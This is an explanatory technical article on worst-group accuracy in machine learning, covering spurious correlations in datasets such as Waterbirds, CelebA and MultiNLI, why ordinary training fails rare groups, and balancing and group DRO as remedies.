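# Worst-group accuracy and distributional robustness in machine learning models

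## What is worst-group accuracy, and how can a high average hide a failure?

Worst-group accuracy is a machine learning model's lowest accuracy on any of several groups of cases that researchers have defined in advance. It is a gauge of distributional robustness, which is how well a model keeps its accuracy when the data it is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Average accuracy over all cases is a poor gauge of this because a rare group contributes so little to the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The network labelled 97.3% of test photographs correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst.

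### Ordinary training, groups and features

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers fit it to training data, which are examples whose correct labels are known, and then measure its accuracy on test data not used in the fitting. Fitting changes the network's internal weights in very small steps, most of which do not change the number of mistakes, so it uses a finer measure of error called the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

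Ordinary training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss ℓ over the n training examples, each a pair of input x and label y:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Training minimises the average loss over all n training examples, so each example has a weight of 1/n. A kind of case that makes up 1% of the examples therefore has 1% of the weight in that average.

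An example has a label and attributes, which are other recordable properties, such as the background of a photograph, the sex of the person in it, or the hospital that took an X-ray. In most of this research, a group is one combination of a label and an attribute. For example, a dataset with two kinds of bird and two kinds of background has four groups.

A core feature is the part of the input that determines the label, while a spurious feature only accompanies the label in the training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give several examples in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Most ImageNet pictures labelled "butterfly" also contain flowers, and most pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding it. Networks for detecting pneumonia have relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays. Whether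 a feature is spurious depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the bird problem by making the background the label, which made the bird the spurious feature.

### The formulas

Write G for the set of groups, n_g for the number of examples in group g, and Acc_g for the fraction of them that the model labels correctly. Average accuracy weights each group by its size:

$$\text{Average accuracy} = \sum_{g \in G} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g$$

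Worst-group accuracy ignores size and takes the minimum:

$$\text{Worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g \in G} \text{Acc}_g$$

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, use adjusted accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy. Adjusted accuracy is the plain mean of the group accuracies, which equals the accuracy on a test set with equally many examples from every group. They prefer it for mathematical work because it changes smoothly, while worst-group accuracy has a kink wherever a different group becomes the worst.

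The group with the lowest accuracy can differ from the group with the highest loss. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 for every example in one group. Its accuracy on that group is 100%, and its average loss is 0.67. In another group, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for nine examples in ten and 0.4 for the tenth. Its accuracy falls to 90%, but its average loss is only 0.10. This matters in practice because training methods work on the loss, while published results mostly report accuracy.

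### Waterbirds, worked by hand

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset so that they could control the spurious feature, the background. They started from bird photographs labeled by species, each with a pixel-level outline of the bird. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) became "waterbirds", and all other species became "landbirds". They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water scene (an ocean or natural lake) or a land scene (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training data, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and the rest on the opposite background.

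The table combines the resulting group sizes with made-up but realistic accuracies.

| Group | Training images | Share of training data | Illustrative accuracy | Points contributed to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99% | 72.22 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 84% | 3.22 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 95% | 20.94 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 60% | 0.70 |
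| All | 4,795 | 100% | | 97.1 |

The average in these proportions is 97.1% and the worst-group accuracy is 60%. If the classifier got every waterbird on land wrong, the average would fall only to 96.4%. If it got every one right, the average would rise to 97.6%. The whole range from total failure to perfection on that group moves the headline figure by little more than a point, which a developer could easily put down to chance. (Anyone checking the counts should know that Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, print them with the two kinds of bird exchanged. The 56 images are waterbirds on land.)

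Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds test set has half of each kind of bird on each background. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it this way because a test set with the training proportions would have had too few images from the rare groups to measure accuracy on them reliably. For the classifier in the table, a raw average over the test set would be about 88%, and the adjusted accuracy is 84.5%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which gives the 97%. "Average accuracy on Waterbirds" can therefore mean at least two things, and figures from different papers may not be comparable.

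Some of the labels are wrong. *MaskTune* (2022), a paper on a method for reducing reliance on spurious features, found landbirds labeled as waterbirds because their species had similar names. The paper released a corrected version of the dataset and reran two standard methods on it. Many later studies, including *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), use the uncorrected version so that their results are comparable with earlier ones.

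### Hair colour and contradiction

The other two datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used come from existing collections, so nobody set their group proportions by hand. One of them, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to predict whether the person's hair is blond, and the attribute is whether the person is male or female. In the 162,770 training images, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images.

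MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The classifier has to decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and when they wanted a contradiction they often reached for a negation. Sagawa and colleagues therefore took as the attribute the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Three labels and two values of the attribute give six groups. Of the training pairs with one of these words, 76.1% are contradictions, against a third of all pairs. Entailments with a negation are the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues reshuffled the data to put half of it into training and the rest into validation and testing, again so that the rare groups would be big enough to measure. (Validation data are a third portion, on which developers compare settings before the final test.)

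With ordinary training to convergence and standard settings, their models gave these results:

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy persists with newer software and baselines. *SAGE* (2026) reports that ordinary training on CelebA reaches 95.5% accuracy on average and 44.6% in the worst group.

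Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training varies a great deal with how that training is done. On Waterbirds, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, got 32.2% with a network trained from scratch, without the usual pretraining on ImageNet. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% with a pretrained network. They tried fifty combinations of settings and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so the group labels helped even though the training itself never used them. A figure for ordinary training is a fair baseline only for other methods run under the same conditions.

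Small groups also make the measurement noisy. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. For one set of ordinary CelebA models, Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for worst-group accuracy and 0.2 for average accuracy. Differences of two or three points in worst-group accuracy between methods on this dataset mean little unless they hold across several runs.

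### Four ways for the proportions to go wrong

In each of these datasets the trouble comes from proportions. Researchers speak of subpopulation shift when the groups in use are the same as in training and only their shares have changed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split this into four kinds. They treat an input x as core features x_core plus an attribute a, and apply Bayes' rule to the probability of a label y:

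$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to stay the same between training and use. The second depends on how the attribute is distributed, and the third on how common each label is. Either of these two can mislead a model that has learned its value from the training data if that value changes in use.

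In the Waterbirds training set, a landbird is about 19 times as likely as a waterbird to have a land background (95% against 5%), and landbirds are 3.3 times as common overall. Multiplying these factors gives training-set odds of 62 to 1 that a bird on a land background is a landbird, without looking at the bird itself. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between backgrounds, so the factor of 19 should be 1.

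The first of the four kinds is a spurious correlation, in which an attribute goes with a label in training but not in use. In the cats-and-dogs dataset MetaShift, cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, so a classifier can label a dog on a sofa as a cat.

Attribute imbalance occurs when some values of an attribute are scarce, even if the attribute has no link to the label. Yang and colleagues' example is MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, grouped by the patient's race and sex and by whether the image shows any illness. The largest group contains 22.6% of the training images and the smallest 2.6%.

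Class imbalance means that one label is scarce. Pan and colleagues give the example of skin-cancer diagnosis, where benign cases far outnumber malignant ones, so a model will tend to predict "benign" when a case is unclear.

Yang and colleagues call the last kind attribute generalisation. It arises when an attribute never occurs with a given label in training but does in use. They studied it with NICO++, a set of pictures of 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass, water and dim light. They removed from training every pairing of object and context with fewer than 75 pictures. At test time, the model has to recognise those objects in those contexts.

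Most real datasets mix several kinds of subpopulation shift. Waterbirds has a spurious correlation, an imbalance of backgrounds (74% land) and an imbalance of birds (77% landbirds). How to classify a dataset is also partly a matter of judgement. Sagawa and colleagues present MultiNLI as a case of spurious correlation, whereas Yang and colleagues list it only under attribute imbalance. Yang and colleagues measure a spurious correlation by how much knowing the attribute helps predict the label across the whole dataset. In MultiNLI, the attribute is the presence of any of four negation words, which are strongly correlated with the label but appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, so they help little overall.

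### New environments

A change of proportions differs from a change of place. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describe both with one formula. The data are a mixture of domains d (hospitals, regions, cameras), each with its own distribution P_d and a share q_d:

$$P = \sum_{d} q_d P_d$$

In subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also occurs in training, but the shares q_d change. In domain generalisation, the test domains are new, as when a model trained to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals is used at a fourth that stains its slides differently. Koh and colleagues usually measure the largest error over the domains for subpopulation shift and the average error on the new data for domain generalisation.

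Some problems involve both a new environment and groups already seen in training. Koh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies land use from satellite images. Its test images come from later years than its training images, which makes them a new environment, but they cover the same regions of the world, so performance is measured by accuracy in the worst region. The classifier's accuracy is 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

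In the fourth kind of shift in *Change is Hard*, a combination is missing from the training data. The paper counts this missing combination as a subpopulation whose training share is zero, but under the definition in *WILDS*, a domain absent from training makes the problem one of domain generalisation. Under either classification, reweighting the training data cannot supply the missing examples.

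### A high minimum, equal accuracy, stable accuracy

People who want a "robust" or "fair" classifier may want a high minimum accuracy across groups, so that none does badly, equal accuracy for every group, or accuracy that stays stable when the data change. Papers easily switch between these goals. For instance, LaBonte and colleagues describe the goal as "roughly uniform performance" over the groups but measure the minimum, which is a different quantity.

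Four imaginary Waterbirds classifiers show how the aims come apart. The averages use the training proportions.

| Classifier | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Average | Minimum | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High average | 99% | 84% | 95% | 60% | 97.1% | 60% | 39 points |
| High minimum | 96% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95.0% | 88% | 8 points |
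| Equal | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 80% | 0 points |
| Background-bound | 95% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 93.2% | 60% | 35 points |

The equal classifier has no accuracy gap between groups, but it is less accurate for every group than the high-minimum classifier, so anyone who cares about the worst-off group should prefer the high-minimum one. Yang and colleagues note that when the groups are demographic, maximising worst-group accuracy is what the fairness literature calls minimax fairness. That standard permits a gap as long as closing it would not help the worst-off group.

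A classifier's average accuracy can hold steady under one change in the data and fall under another. If the mix of birds shifts from 77% landbirds to an even split, and each kind of bird keeps its usual backgrounds, the classifier that relies on the background stays at 93.2%. Someone who tested only that shift would call it perfectly stable, but its worst-group accuracy is still 60%, and its average drops to 77.5% if each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

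When only the proportions of the groups change, average accuracy stays between the lowest and highest group accuracies, because it is a weighted mean of them. The high-minimum classifier will therefore score at least 88% on any mixture of the four groups. A classifier's average is the same for every mixture if and only if it is equally accurate on every group.

The guarantee holds only if accuracy within each group stays the same, and it may not in a new environment. Li and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the tumour slides and measured 95.2% accuracy at the hospitals that had supplied the training data, but 78.3% at a new one. Even if accuracy had been exactly 95.2% at every training hospital, making the minimum high and the hospitals perfectly equal, it would still have fallen by about 17 points at the new hospital.

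### Training on preferences

All of this assumes that each example has a correct label. Preference training, the usual way of shaping a chatbot's answers, instead uses records of which of two outputs people prefer for the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a second network trained to score chosen outputs above rejected ones. They then adjust the chatbot towards outputs with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. In their standard forms, both methods minimise an average loss over the recorded choices, just as ERM does over labelled examples, so people whose preferences are rare in the data have little weight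 in the objective, like the 56 waterbirds on land.

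## Why does ordinary training fail the smallest group?

A rare group carries little weight in the average loss, but that alone does not explain the failures on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, because large networks can fit every training example, common or rare. By the end of ordinary training, the networks in Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 study had a worst-group accuracy of at least 99.9% on the training data of all three datasets, but only 41% to 66% on the test data. They often failed to generalise from the rare examples they had trained on to new ones of the same kind.

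Sagawa and colleagues also tried two ways to keep a network from fitting its training data perfectly during ordinary training. They either stopped after a few passes through the data or heavily penalized large weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on training data and then on test data.

| Ordinary training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | 100.0% / 60.0% | 99.9% / 41.1% | 99.9% / 65.7% |
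| Stopped early | 7.1% / 6.7% | 14.2% / 25.0% | 78.6% / 66.0% |
| Heavy weight penalty | 35.7% / 21.3% | 40.4% / 37.8% | not given |

A developer who checked each group's training accuracy on the two image datasets would notice the problem in the lower two rows but miss it in the first.

The usual explanation is that the network picks up the spurious feature early in training, because using it lowers the loss on most examples. The network then fits the few exceptions using details specific to each one, such as the exact pattern of branches behind one duck. Those details do not recur in new photographs, so the network still labels a new waterbird on land according to its background.

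### A model small enough to work by hand

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, put this explanation into a synthetic model, which Idrissi and colleagues later adapted. In the adapted version, the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features:

$$x = (\gamma_{\text{core}}\,x_{\text{core}},\ \gamma_{\text{spu}}\,x_{\text{spu}},\ \gamma_{\text{noise}}\,x_{\text{noise}})$$

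The core and spurious values each lie close to +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The noise values are random numbers around zero with the same standard deviation, and are unrelated to the label. Each γ scales its feature. The classifier multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and predicts the score's sign.

| Parameter | Value | Effect on the trained classifier |
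|---|---|---|
| Core correlation | 1 | The core feature alone could classify practically every example |
| Spurious correlation | 0.8 | The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples; the other 10% are the minority groups |
| Core scale | 1 | The weight on the core feature grows slowly |
| Spurious scale | 4 | The weight on the spurious feature grows fast, and each unit of it moves the score four times as far |
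| Noise scale | 20 | Very small weights are enough to memorise an example |

The first training step already shows the effect of the two smaller scales. If all weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times that feature. This average is 1 × 1 = 1 for the core feature and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for the spurious one. Multiplying each average by the feature's scale again gives its contribution to the score, which is 1 for the core feature and 12.8 for the spurious one. In these units, and ignoring noise, a typical majority example now has a score of 13.8 toward the correct label, and a typical minority example has a score of 11.8 toward the wrong one.

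During training, each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability the classifier still gives to the wrong label. For majority examples this probability soon becomes small, so most of the later changes to the weights come from the minority examples. Putting more weight on either the core feature or the noise features would correct these examples. Two random vectors with 1,200 entries are nearly at right angles, so changing the weights along one example's noise vector changes that example's score a great deal and hardly affects any other.

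Gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards the smallest weights that separate the training data by a given margin, and here memorising is cheap. Suppose every training example must reach a score of at least 1 in the right direction. The core feature alone does this with a weight of 1, so the squared size of the weights is 1. A weight of 1/4 on the spurious feature (squared size 0.06) settles the majority and leaves each minority example at −1. Noise vectors here have a squared length of about 10,800, so moving one example from −1 to +1 adds only 4/10,800 to the squared size. A hundred minority examples add 0.04, for a total of 0.10. With a noise scale of 1 instead of 20, the same hundred would add about 15, and the core feature would be the cheaper way to fit the data. (This ignores the spread of the features and the slight overlap between noise vectors, and the exact solution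 mixes all three kinds of feature.)

Idrissi and colleagues trained the classifier with eight random seeds and mapped its predictions. The predictions depended almost entirely on the spurious feature, except in small pockets around the minority training examples, where the noise features made them correct. A new minority example has different noise, so it falls outside these pockets and is misclassified.

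### The background before the bird

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) looked for the same order of learning in a standard image network trained on Waterbirds. This network is nonlinear, and the scale of the background was not set by hand. Every few epochs, they fed it training photographs of landbirds on land in three versions: whole, bird only, and background only. The output for the background alone settled much sooner than the output for the bird alone.

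They also derived a condition for when this should happen. Let α be the share of majority examples, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and core features. The spurious feature dominates the start of training if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

On Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the background needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. When the condition holds, there is an early period in which the expected loss is below log 2, the loss from giving both classes equal probability, for every majority example and above it for every minority example. The proof uses an approximation in which a very wide network behaves almost linearly. Fazla and Hashemi don't define "strength", which makes the condition hard to check on real photographs. If strength means the squared scale, the condition for the synthetic model is 16 × 0.8 > 1, and the left side equals the 12.8 to 1 ratio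 in the first training step.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, do not use the near-linear approximation. Their inputs are lists of d values, each +1 or −1. The first two values are the core features. The label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, so neither is informative without the other. The third value is the spurious feature, which equals the label in most examples (the majority group). They prove that a two-layer network learns the third value first during training. Its weights on the core and spurious features both grow exponentially, but the spurious ones have a head start of roughly a factor of √d. Later, the network classifies the majority examples so well that they barely change the weights, and the core weights nearly stop growing. Accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even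 with enough data to learn the core rule if there were no spurious feature.

That result is for an extreme case, in which the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero as d grows. With a fixed share, the outcome can be different. In simulations with 100 values and ten neurons, several neurons took up the core rule after about 500 steps when the minority was large enough, while others kept the spurious feature. For a simplified single neuron and a minority share s, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the core weight grows at the rate

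$$R(s) = 2s(1-s)\log\frac{1-s}{s}$$

The rate is 0.40 for a minority of 10% and 0.09 for a minority of 1%, so the core feature takes more than four times as long to catch up with the smaller minority. They have not proved the result for the full network.

### How much is memorisation?

The network in that theory sees fresh examples at every step, so it can never memorise one. Given enough time and a large enough minority, it learned the core rule. Ordinary training goes through the same examples many times. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested whether being able to memorise changes the outcome. They took a close relative of the synthetic model, with a spurious feature that matched the label in 90% of training examples, and trained a classifier on it with and without noise features. Without noise features, the classifier learned the spurious feature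 first, then moved over to the core feature and did well on new minority examples. When noise features were included, it reached zero training loss but failed on new minority examples. For a linear classifier, Bayat and colleagues proved that both outcomes hold in the limit of very large datasets.

The evidence from real networks is less direct. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the probability of the correct label for a Waterbirds training image would fall if that image were left out of training. The drop tended to be larger for the minority groups, as expected if the network memorizes those images individually. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for where a Waterbirds model might store such memories by switching off up to three channels (the units of a convolutional network), chosen for their large gradients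 or weights. Training accuracy shifted by up to 11.96 points in a minority group and by no more than 2.15 points in either majority group. *FairDropout* (2025) similarly reports that it takes fewer neurons to flip the prediction for a minority example than for a majority one.

These experiments fit the memorisation account but do not prove it. The network that You and colleagues probed had a training accuracy of only 48% on landbirds on water and 70% on waterbirds on land, so it had not memorised much of either group. Also, when a network classifies an example correctly by only a small margin, any disturbance is more likely to change its prediction, whether or not it memorised the example. You and colleagues partly answer this second objection. In nearly all their set-ups, disturbing the chosen channels lowered minority accuracy on the training data while test accuracy stayed fairly stable.

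The results from Sagawa and colleagues also show that, on two image datasets, late training taught networks something that generalised to new members of the rare groups, as well as letting them memorise training examples. Worst-group test accuracy was 6.7% with early stopping and 60.0% at convergence on Waterbirds, and it rose from 25.0% to 41.1% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a text dataset, it stayed at about 66%, while training accuracy on the worst group rose by 21 points. Later work on last-layer retraining confirmed that such networks contain usable information about the core feature.

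Memorisation is not always harmful. Bayat and colleagues found that, in a regression task with slightly wrong target values, a model could learn the true curve and use faint example-specific details only to fit the errors, without harming its predictions elsewhere. Memorisation is harmful when it replaces learning the core feature.

### Do larger models make it worse?

If spare capacity lets a network memorise, a smaller network might be forced to learn the core feature. In 2020, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found evidence for this in models trained with reweighting, which gives each rare example a larger share of the loss to make up for its group's small size. On CelebA, worst-group error rose from 25.6% to over 60% as the network grew. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among models too small to fit all the training data and 42.4% among those large enough to do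 so. Average error fell with size. Under ordinary training, however, the worst group did badly at every size. The larger models lost the benefit of reweighting, which has little effect once every training example has a loss close to zero.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues explain the failure by how many examples a classifier must memorise. In their version of the synthetic model, the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. A classifier that relied on the core feature would have to memorise unusual examples from every group, whereas one that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority. A tendency towards small weights favours the second classifier because it has less to memorise. They proved that reweighting works in this model when there are no noise features and fails when there are enough of them. Their simulations also showed that increasing model size did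 more harm when the majority was larger and when the spurious feature was clearer relative to the core one.

Later experiments on ordinary training had different results. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting tested. Pretrained models improved with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while models trained from scratch stayed about the same. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger pretrained models could also do better on the worst group when fine-tuned on data with the same number of examples for each label. These findings don't contradict the 2020 result, since the training methods differ, but they show that bigger models don't always rely more on spurious features.

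Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, offer a theory of why size might stop mattering. They measure reliance on a spurious feature by a swap. Keep the blue background of a boat picture, replace the boat with an unrelated foreground, and see how far the model's output still goes with the label "boat". For plain linear regression with more training examples than features and no penalty on large weights, the expected reliance is zero. A penalty λ makes it positive, because the background offers a way to predict the label with smaller weights. They then show that a very wide model with random, fixed first-layer weights behaves like linear regression with a penalty of

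$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = 2d\left(\frac{r}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{\mu^2 p}\right)$$

Here n is the number of training examples, p is the number of trainable weights, and d is the dimension of both the core feature and the spurious one. The strength of the linear part of the network's activation function is μ², and r is the strength of the non-linear part divided by μ², so r is larger the further the function is from a straight line. The first term remains even if the developer sets λ to zero, so a wide model of this kind relies on the background even without an explicit penalty. Because p appears only in the second term, adding weights to a model that is already very wide no longer changes its reliance, which fits the flat results for networks trained from scratch.

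The same theory gives one reason why tuning for average performance does not remove the problem. As long as boats in the test data also tend to have blue backgrounds, the background helps predict the label. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough training examples per feature, the penalty that minimizes average test loss lies in a range where the model relies on the background, and does so more as the penalty increases. A developer who chooses the penalty this way will therefore get a model that uses the background.

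## What works when every training example carries a group label?

If every training example has a group label, a developer can change how much each group counts in training. Balancing fixes each group's share before training, usually making the shares equal. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) adjusts the shares during training, giving more weight to groups with high loss. Either method can raise worst-group accuracy by tens of percentage points on Waterbirds and CelebA. The gains depend on how closely the network fits its training data and on whether the validation data also have group labels.

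### Balancing the groups

Subsampling keeps every example of the smallest group and an equal number, picked at random, from each of the others. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Each kind of bird then appears equally often on land and on water, so the background alone no longer helps predict the label. On MultiNLI, subsampling leaves 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs.

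Reweighting keeps all the examples and multiplies the loss of each one by a weight that depends on its group:

$$w_g = \frac{n}{m\,n_g}$$

Here m is the number of groups. On Waterbirds, the weight is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land, so each waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Researchers often sample the rare examples more frequently instead, which has the same effect on average.

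Subsampling and reweighting both balance the groups, but they can produce different classifiers. Idrissi and colleagues explain why using logistic regression on data that a straight boundary can separate. If training runs long enough, it tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest to it. Reweighting leaves those examples in place, so the final boundary is the same as without it. Subsampling deletes some of them, which moves the boundary. Reweighting therefore has a lasting effect only with regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights or early stopping, which keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely.

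If training stops early enough, reweighting becomes a kind of subsampling. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, training for the best reweighted Waterbirds model stopped after three passes, or about 14,400 random draws. By then, training had used each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times, but had probably never used a third of the images of landbirds on land.

### How group DRO works

Distributionally robust optimisation in general minimises the worst expected loss over a chosen set of distributions, the uncertainty set. One common choice is every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues point out that such a set can contain implausible distributions, and that guarding against them makes a model too pessimistic. Group DRO restricts the set to mixtures of the defined groups. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g, and q_g is that group's share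 of the mixture, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{g} q_g = 1$$

The inner maximum looks hard to find, since there are infinitely many mixtures. But a weighted average can never exceed the largest of the numbers in it, and it equals that number when all the weight is there. With group losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 1.2, an equal mixture has a loss of 0.5, and shifting weight towards the last group raises it until it reaches 1.2. So the worst mixture always consists of a single group (or of several, if they tie), and the objective becomes

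$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

An obvious way to train on this is to find the worst group at each step and update the model on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight for every group and changes the weights gradually. The weights start out equal, and each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and then an example from it. Compute the loss ℓ on that example.
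2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, scaled by the group's new weight.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a full-batch version, which updates all the groups at once from their average losses. The table shows one update with a step size of 0.5 and illustrative losses for the four Waterbirds groups.

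| Group | Old weight | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.051 | 0.20 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.284 | 0.24 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.105 | 0.21 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.822 | 0.35 |

The next gradient step minimises 0.20 times the first loss plus 0.24 times the second, and so on. In ordinary training, waterbirds on land would have a weight of 0.012. If the losses never changed, ten updates would bring that group's weight to 0.96. In real training, the group's loss falls as the model learns to classify it, and its weight shrinks again once that loss is below the other groups' losses. Because the exponentials multiply from step to step, a group's weight reflects all its past losses, and one unlucky batch changes it little.

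Sagawa and colleagues found that the extra bookkeeping changed running time by less than 5% compared with ordinary training. Researchers have since applied the same update to human preferences, using groups of people instead of groups of images.

For convex losses, which have no local minimum other than the global one, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges. Let ε_T be the gap between the worst-group loss of the average of the first T models and the lowest achievable worst-group loss. Then

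$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le \frac{2\sqrt{10}\;m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{R^2 D^2 + K^2 \log m}$$

R, D and K are upper limits on the size of the model's weights, the gradient and the loss, respectively. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many steps, and the guarantee weakens as the number of groups m grows.

Later work extends the guarantee to other settings. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, study a network of computers that each hold their own data and jointly minimise the largest of their losses. They prove a rate of √((log m)/T) for the model each computer ends up with, whereas earlier results covered only an average model that no computer held. There is little theory for non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks. Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, handle one non-convex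 case, a single neuron with a squared loss, and prove that their algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best worst-group result even when some labels are arbitrarily wrong. For the networks people use in practice, the evidence that group DRO works is experimental.

### When the network fits everything

Group DRO has a weakness in large networks. If a network's loss is close to zero on every training example, its average loss and worst-group loss are both close to zero. Ordinary training then already nearly minimizes the group DRO objective, but the network can still fail on new examples from the rare group.

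When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with standard settings, group DRO's worst-group test accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. On MultiNLI it was less than a point higher. They describe the result as no improvement, but in their Waterbirds results, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9%. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data perfectly, and group DRO may have led the network to a better one, but its objective doesn't guarantee this.

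They then tried group DRO with the same two restraints they had applied to ordinary training. They raised the weight penalty from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. In separate runs, they stopped the image networks after one pass through the data instead of 300 or 50, and the language network after three passes instead of 20. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for ordinary training, then for group DRO.

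| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | not given |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

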